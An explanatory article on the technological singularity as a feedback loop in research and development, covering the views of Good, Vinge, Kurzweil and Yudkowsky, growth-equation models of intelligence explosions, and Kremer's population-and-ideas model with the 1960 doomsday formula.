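# The technological singularity as a feedback loop in research and development

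## What the singularity is, and the argument about research

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. Some writers expect it within decades and others think it will never come, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Most versions involve a feedback loop in which better tools make research faster and faster research produces better tools. According to one argument, this feedback will stay too weak or too slow as long as human minds do the research, so a singularity could not happen until there are better minds or new ones.

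The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted the word in a 1983 opinion article. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), it became widely known through Vinge's 1993 essay and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a place where some regularity fails and, as in physics, the rules change. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

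### Growth and feedback

Research is the search for new knowledge, and development turns that knowledge into things that work, such as a vaccine, an engine or a program. Some of those things are then used in research. Engineers design computer chips on computers, and biologists read genomes with machines developed from earlier biology and engineering. In this research loop, technology speeds up research and research improves technology. Every industrial society has such a loop, but so far none has accelerated out of control.

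A growth rate is the increase over a period divided by the amount at the start. A quantity that begins at 100 and gains 10 a year grows linearly. It reaches 600 after fifty years, while its growth rate falls from 10 percent to under 2 percent. If it gains 10 percent a year instead, it grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years and exceeding 11,000 after fifty. People misjudge such curves because so much of the growth happens at the end. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later, the pads have multiplied 128-fold and cover the whole lake.

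Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and stays finite forever. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose a technology takes ten years to double in quality, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years, so in theory the technology would become infinitely good in year twenty. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that not all super-exponential growth is singular. Using a singular model doesn't require believing in the infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Modellers expect the equation to stop fitting before the date arrives, much as an exponential stops fitting a population once overcrowding sets in.

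A feedback loop's strength is separate from its speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on whether machines could improve themselves explosively, illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn slowly out of a pile of uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. A chain reaction dies out if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's surplus doubled the neutron level every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had supplied the same surplus on their own, the loop would have been equally strong but about 1,200 times as fast, doubling the level every tenth of a second. The research loop likewise has a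 strength, which is how much further improvement each improvement brings, and a generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes.

### Three things the word can mean

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. One of them, "self improving technology", is the research loop. Another, infinite progress in finite time, had few defenders or none, but Sandberg complained that critics took it for the standard meaning and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. Most of the rest fall into three groups that Yudkowsky (2007) had already identified: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each group.

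Kurzweil's version of the singularity, accelerating change, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past will underestimate what is coming. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives two mechanisms. People use the methods of one stage to create the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective they put more resources into it, so that the rate of exponential growth itself grows. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. Simple compounding gives roughly 15,000, so the figure is the right size if the doubling is real. The doubling is the weak part of the estimate because "progress" across all technologies has no agreed unit. Kurzweil's singularity is the period when the curve looks vertical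 to an unenhanced human, although growth rates remain finite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that machines will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that the Singularity will arrive by 2045. Kurzweil also writes of a "knee" where the curve turns explosive, but a pure exponential has no such point, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

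The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Yudkowsky both quote the passage without this proviso. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

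Given the definition, the inference that better machines would follow is hard to reject. The passage leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last, which is the strength of the loop, and how long the work would take, which is its speed. In his strong version, Yudkowsky addresses the strength by supposing that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like the fissions in Fermi's pile above the threshold.

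Vinge supplied the horizon. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and named the cause as the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways in which science might get there:

1. Computers may "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may do the same.
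3. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biology may improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady trend in hardware, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations faster still would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already felt the effect as "an opaque wall across the future" that they could not extrapolate past.

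In the strong version of the horizon argument, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can say where a chess computer will move without playing at its level. The chess comparison supports only a more limited claim, because a weak player can still predict that the computer will win. Kurzweil thinks people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

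Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims can all be true together. Technology could speed up over centuries and eventually produce minds above the human level, and those minds could then improve themselves in ways that outsiders struggle to foresee. The strong versions of the claims conflict. If progress follows a smooth curve that anyone can extend to 2099, then the arrival of superhuman minds did not change its pace, which contradicts the explosion claim. It also means that the world of 2099 can be forecast, which contradicts the horizon claim. The explosion and horizon claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, because a confident account of how fast superintelligence will arise is itself a forecast about superhuman minds. Vinge avoids the worst of these conflicts by using the hardware trend to date the event and not to describe what follows.

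AISafety.info, an educational site, reports that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term "singularity" much because writers have used it inconsistently.

### The argument in four steps

The argument about research runs as follows:

1. A singularity needs technology to speed up research strongly enough and quickly enough.
2. The number, speed and ability of human minds limit research.
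3. Ordinary tools do little to change any of these.
4. So a singularity needs improved humans or new intelligences.

The argument depends on what "singularity" means in step 1. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, which Vinge thought would on its own bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb. If the word means the arrival of superhuman intelligence, step 4 is true by definition and the first three steps are unnecessary. The argument is substantive only if the word refers to the pace of progress.

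Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes a historical case for steps 2 and 3. Agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that compounded, yet none of them allowed people to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic procedures that their neural circuits run. In 1993, Vinge had described what would happen if a limit of this kind were permanent. Hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have a golden age of powerful machines, but progress would end. In 2005 he half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software, which is a smaller share of the total every time. The argument doesn't require outcomes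 this gloomy. Steps 2 and 3 are compatible with steady exponential progress for a long time, and rule out only runaway progress driven by ordinary tools.

Step 3 also requires distinguishing tools from minds, which is hard. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that broad standard, a person with a search engine is already an improved human, and step 4 excludes almost nothing.

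Artificial intelligence also blurs the line between a powerful tool and a new intelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that scientists already described themselves as two or three times more productive than before AI, and that progress would look quite different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Altman runs OpenAI, a leading AI company, so he is not a neutral source. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", by which, Fortune (2025) explained, he meant researchers using AI to develop more capable AI, not systems that rewrite themselves unaided. A large speed-up from such AI counts against step 3 if the AI is a powerful tool, but is expected under step 4 if it is a new intelligence, however limited.

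The two ways out in step 4 predate the 1965 passage. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than any science ever had. If machines had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women, who might themselves find a way past it. He guessed the date would be 1978.

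New intelligences need not be cleverer than people for step 4 to hold. Step 2 includes number and speed as well as ability, so a machine of ordinary ability would also loosen the limit if its owners could copy it a million times or run it very fast. Vinge, however, doubted that a faster mind could substitute for a deeper one. "Greater intelligence" is therefore an imprecise label for the conclusion, and some disputes about it are over whether a million ordinary minds qualify as greater intelligence.

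Greater intelligence is necessary for a singularity if none can happen without it, and sufficient if its arrival would bring one about. The four steps concern only necessity. Good's 1965 passage concerns only sufficiency, since it describes how an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an explosion and leaves open whether anything else could. Vinge held both views, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can accept either one alone. For example, someone might reject necessity because they think better instruments and many more trained researchers could bring about a singularity, or reject sufficiency because they think brilliant machines would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow and factories to be built.

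In a note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, the editor raised that second doubt, warning that certain scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent machine intelligence for many years. The editor's example was psychical research, in which able scientists had worked for decades without decisive progress. This is a weak example, since a field can also stall when there is nothing in it to find.

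## When a feedback loop in research runs away

A research loop has to be both strong and quick to cause a singularity, and many feedback loops are neither. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first in a series of sceptical posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1 percent a year. The interest earns interest, so there is feedback, but the balance takes about 70 years to double and another 70 to double again.

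### The growth equation

Many models of such loops come down to one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the technology level, which can be any quantity that research raises, such as productivity or software efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly a higher A speeds up further improvement. Doubling A doubles the speed at p = 1, quadruples it at p = 2, and raises it by only about 41 percent at p = 0.5.

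Technology feeds back into research in all of these cases, but the long-run results differ greatly. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.02 a year, so technology initially improves by 2 percent a year whatever the exponent.

| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | never |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | never |
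| 1.1 | 33 years | 31 years | 29 years | in year 500 |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | in year 50 |

Each doubling adds twice as much technology as the one before, at 2^p times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. At p = 2 that factor is one half, and doubling times of 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on add up to only 50. At p = 0.5 the factor is about 1.41, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Technology still improves and eventually passes any level, but its percentage growth falls towards zero.

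For any p above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite. With these starting values, it is 1/(k(p−1)) years. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the singularity comes later as p falls towards 1, but still occurs as long as p stays above 1. At p = 1.01 it occurs after 5,000 years, and annual growth would rise only from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent in the first three centuries. Whether anyone would notice a mathematical singularity approaching therefore depends on how far p is above 1.

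Economists have tended to avoid such exponents. Sandberg describes a paper that accepted only p = 1, because a higher exponent makes knowledge infinite at some future date and a lower one makes it zero at some past date. At p = 0.5 in the table, for example, A was zero a hundred years before the start. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process does not have to hold for all time.

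Growth can also fall in the narrow gap between exponential and singular. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 and suggested that growth might follow A log A instead. He reasoned that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. If growth follows A log A, log A grows exponentially, which makes A doubly exponential. After n doublings, the next one takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit, so the growth rate rises forever but A never reaches infinity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again.

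### Where the research labour comes from

The growth equation gives no reason for p to be high or low. Many recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which includes the people doing the research. Let L be the number of researchers. If twice as many researchers always achieved twice as much, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to L. In practice they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, so Jones raised L to a power λ, the parallelisation penalty, which is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the growth rate that a given team can achieve falls as A rises. Dividing by A^β, where β measures these diminishing returns, gives

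growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

where δ is the productivity of a researcher. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so multiplying both sides by A gives Jones's research equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

If the number of researchers is fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1, so a fixed group of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Better technology still raises the absolute speed of improvement if β is less than 1, but this feedback is too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

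Growth can stay exponential if the number of researchers keeps rising. The growth rate holds steady when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when research input doubles. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, technology grows by about 1 percent a year. Jones used population growth to explain the exponential rise of technology in this way.

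The behaviour changes if technology supplies the researchers. Suppose the researchers are programs, A is the efficiency of their software and C is the available computing power. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same machines, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, so the loop runs away. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.67 and p is 0.8, so growth slows even though every researcher is a machine and every improvement creates more of them.

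Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the threshold for acceleration with an example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 percent. At 400 units of input, it needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1 percent. If it produces 80 instead, inputs grow by 2 percent, and if 800 units of input then produce 320, they grow by 4 percent. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of input more than doubles the output, because a larger system must add more units to grow at the same rate.

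Real cases may lie between a fixed number of researchers and fully automated research. Suppose the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A^s, where s is 0 if technology adds nothing to research labour and 1 if it supplies all of it. The exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, and growth runs away only if s × r is above 1. With r = 1.5, s would have to exceed two thirds. The claim that ordinary tools do little to multiply or improve minds implies that s is close to 0. If that is right, no plausible r is large enough for growth to run away.

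Jones's equation leaves out research equipment, which technology might supply without supplying minds. Sandberg describes a model in which research uses labour, capital and existing technology, each raised to its own power. Part of the economy's output becomes new capital, so better technology means more equipment. Even with a fixed population, this model produces a singularity if the exponent on capital is larger than β. In principle, then, the loop can close without new minds if equipment is a good enough substitute for them.

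Discoveries come separately and at unpredictable times, but the equations treat progress as smooth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced the smooth curve with random improvements that arrive more often as technology advances. The threshold stayed the same, and in their model an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. However, the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single date, and someone a month away from the explosion would be proportionally as unsure of the remaining time as someone ten years away.

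### How long one trip around the loop takes

The continuous equations measure how strong a loop is but ignore its generation time, treating every improvement as if it began to help research at the moment of discovery. Ord compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds up in steps that are short enough to ignore. The steps in AI research can last months or years, because somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. The argument depends on a tight loop, meaning one that is strong and has a short generation time.

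Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gives an early model in which generation time shrinks. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff supposed that once artificial computer scientists matched the capacity of the whole human profession, the doubling would take two years. Ord gives a simplified version in which machines do all the research, so each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the researchers. If one doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on, so the singularity comes in year 4.

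Solomonoff's full model includes society's annual budget for machines. If that budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire profession, the equations reach infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth just over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. The critical assumption, in his view, was that computing costs would keep falling. Their fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

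In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades under Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the model has a singularity, meaning that speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he made speed merely proportional to knowledge, it grew exponentially, without a singularity. When he made speed proportional to the square of knowledge, the model had a singularity again.

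Ord's theorem separates the length of each trip around the loop from the amount that it adds. Growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps.
- The improvements add up without bound, so that A eventually passes every level.

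Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the times shrink towards zero but their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times shrink only slightly faster, but their sum is finite, at about 101 years. A singularity then follows even if the successive improvements are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the sum of those improvements has no limit.

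A fixed generation time fails the Zeno condition. If each trip around the loop takes a year, only fifty trips can happen in fifty years, and fifty finite improvements leave A finite. The same holds if generation times fall but never go below some minimum, however short. Growth can still be very fast. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases each year by its own square. Its successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the next is more than ten trillion. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A^2, reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version is only at 2. Li and colleagues found that in a model where improvements take effect after a fixed delay, any delay prevents the singularity, and growth is doubly exponential if r is above 1.

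Felten wrote that a literal singularity would require the doubling time to fall to zero, which is necessary but not sufficient. In the sequence just given, A doubles more and more times within each year, so its average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, so a laboratory could produce ever larger gains on an unchanged schedule.

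A singularity is therefore hard to recognise in advance. Ord calculates that if some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, its growth would be super-exponential but never singular, though the early figures would look like the start of a vertical climb. He also argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity is coming without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because faster progress later can offset slow progress at one stage. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

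A technological singularity does not need a mathematical one, however. Commenting on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the real question was whether economic growth could reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity. Ord similarly argues that if automation only made AI research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

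### Chess and the choice of scale

A quick loop may also be too weak to run away. In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten argues that designing better machines might be like playing chess. From the 1980s, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, yet the Elo rating of the best programs rose in almost a straight line. (Elo is the standard scale of playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64 percent of the points.) If skill at designing machines likewise rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, A, then dA/dt = k × log A. After a long time T, A is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely more than linear, so Good's explosion does not happen. Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design is like this, but he found it very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expect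 an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad likewise argues, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the hypothesis rests on unsupported assumptions about growth.

Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Felten put the historical gain of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same record is exponential growth of about 33 percent a year.

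Readers had already raised this objection, and Felten answered it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He accepted that the two scales make identical predictions and that anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He defended Elo as the more natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to rank players by Elo, but it is weak evidence about self-improvement because Elo does not measure how much a machine could contribute to building its successor.

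Felten's argument partly survives rescaling. On his assumptions, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. A sceptic of his choice of scale could take the exponential of that quantity, which grows roughly as T^T, faster than any exponential. The rescaled measure grows super-exponentially where the original did not, but it still has no singularity, because T^T is finite on every date. Ord shows more generally that if one measure grows without bound whenever another does, both give the same answer about whether and when a singularity occurs, though they may differ on everything short of it.

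Efficiency has a more natural scale than intelligence, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. This is one reason recent models use it. The drawback, as Ord notes, is that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on raising their own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and intelligence separately, each with its own returns, and again finds that an explosion requires the relevant returns to be above 1.

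Intelligence is much harder to put into an equation, partly because researchers do not agree on what it is. The computer scientist François Chollet, for instance, argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that knows a great deal because it trained on a vast amount of data might score poorly. Even if researchers agreed on a definition and could rank every AI system by intelligence, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system was than another.

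Current measures of AI show how much depends on this decision. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares time horizons with the ECI, another index of AI capability. Over the same period, the ECI rises slowly in a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially or faster. According to the post, if capability were simply proportional to the time horizon, the improvement from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all progress up to Opus 4.5.

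A measure can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A machine that does a routine task with 99 percent reliability fails on average once in 100 attempts, and at 99.9 percent once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average number of attempts between failures is infinite, although the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one job. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from the way something is measured. He thinks time horizons behave somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon would complete every task of the kind METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

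### Ceilings, floors and the phases of an explosion

Chess skill has a ceiling on any scale, because nobody can do better than perfect play. Felten showed how to estimate it using a hypothetical player who makes a wrong move 1 percent of the time in fifty-move games. She makes about one error every two games, so against a perfect opponent she plays half her games without a mistake and draws those. That gives her at least a quarter of the points, which puts her within 200 Elo points of perfection. In 2018 he cited research that placed the limit, the "Rating of God", at around 3600, when the best programs were at 3400 to 3500.

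Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Growth might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data well before AI reasons perfectly. Even if r starts above 1, Forethought expects it to drop below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits, so any period of acceleration would be the lower part of an S-curve.

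Speed may reach a limit before ability does. One trip around the loop can take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions and tools, or decades, as with developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts of the process also advance, and he thinks each kind of loop has some minimum duration. The time needed to train a new model is one example.

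Suppose each trip around the loop improves technology by 10 percent. The first trip takes a year, and each later trip takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many trips would then fit into ten years, and technology would become infinitely good. Now suppose that no trip can take less than a month. The loop reaches this floor after 24 trips and a little over nine years, with technology about ten times as good as at the start. The singular model is exact up to that point but fails afterward, because technology then improves by a steady 10 percent a month, or slightly more than triples every year.

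Ord divides a plausible explosion into four phases. In phase 0, humans do the research and technology grows exponentially at the pace they can manage. In phase 1, machines take over more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises and the curve is super-exponential. Phase 2 begins when the generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, the remaining room for improvement runs out and the curve levels off. The plateau could lie far below the limits of intelligence, and it might depend on the design of the system that started the process, so two explosions could end at different levels.

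## The loop between people and ideas, and why it slowed

For most of history, ordinary technology increased the number of human minds. A better plough or a hardier crop let the same land feed more people, some of those people had ideas, and a few of the ideas raised output again. Step 3 of the argument, that tools do little to change the number of minds, was therefore false for thousands of years. It became plausible only in the twentieth century, when extra output no longer led to extra people in richer societies.

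The old loop worked because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether ten farmers copy it or ten million do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

### Kremer's model

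In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined this idea with an older one from Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per head falls to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer thought a generous figure, income per head is proportional to A / N^(1/3), where A is the technology level and N is the population. Income per head stays the same only if N rises in proportion to the cube of A, so technology that is 10 percent better eventually supports about 33 percent more people.

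The other half of the model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate is also proportional to the number of people:

dN/dt = k × N^2

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so the population would reach infinity at a finite date.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size alone explained 92 percent of the variation in growth.

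The 92 percent figure overstates how well the model fits. For most of the million years, population and growth were both close to zero by modern standards, so the last two centuries largely determine the slope of the line. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent.

Kremer's other test compares separate regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, almost ending contact between them. The larger regions could support more people, so on his model their technology should have advanced faster and left them more densely populated by 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas. He fitted the model to the Old World's population density and then used it to predict the density of the other regions.

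| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | used to set the model |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, whereas mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the five regions would fall in this order by chance only once in 120 times. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. The prediction for the Americas is also too low by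 a factor of more than six.

Population might have mattered less than this suggests if technology sped up its own progress, however many people there were. Kremer found that technology's growth exponent would then have to be about 4 to match the history of population, which means each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold. The acceleration therefore seems to have needed more people as well as better tools, which is some of the best historical evidence for step 2, that human minds limit research.

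### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had already extrapolated the curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity. In 1960, with 67 years left, that came to about 2.8 billion. The formula differed from the historical estimates by only about 7 percent on average. It reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

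Von Foerster and colleagues attributed the pattern to communication. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, but people who can talk to one another form coalitions against nature, so larger numbers might make each person safer. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded, in what Kremer assumed was a joke, that technology would keep feeding the growing population and that people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

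About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. The formula had predicted roughly 205 billion for the start of 2026. But its failure was hard to see for a long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the article's publication and the predicted date, the population was still above the formula's prediction.

The change in the process behind the model was visible in growth rates long before it was visible in the total population. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by about 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had slipped to 1.8 percent by the 1980s. It fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it for another twenty years.

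### Why richer societies had fewer children

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have little more than two.

Kremer gives several reasons why people have smaller families as they become richer. When wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income by spending time raising children. People spend longer in education. Support between generations changes, so parents may depend less on having many children.

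In the fuller version of his model, the loop itself causes the transition. Technology grows faster as the number of people rises, but people can only have children so fast. At first, population grows quickly enough to keep income per head almost flat. Eventually technology grows faster than population can, so income per head rises, and beyond a certain income people start having fewer children. In the model, rising income therefore keeps the population from becoming infinite, without famine or environmental collapse.

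The generation time of this loop was also unlikely to fall far, because a child needs about two decades to become an adult, and often longer to become a researcher, however good the technology is. Even without the demographic transition, a minimum generation time would have limited growth, as Ord describes for machines, though the human minimum is much longer.

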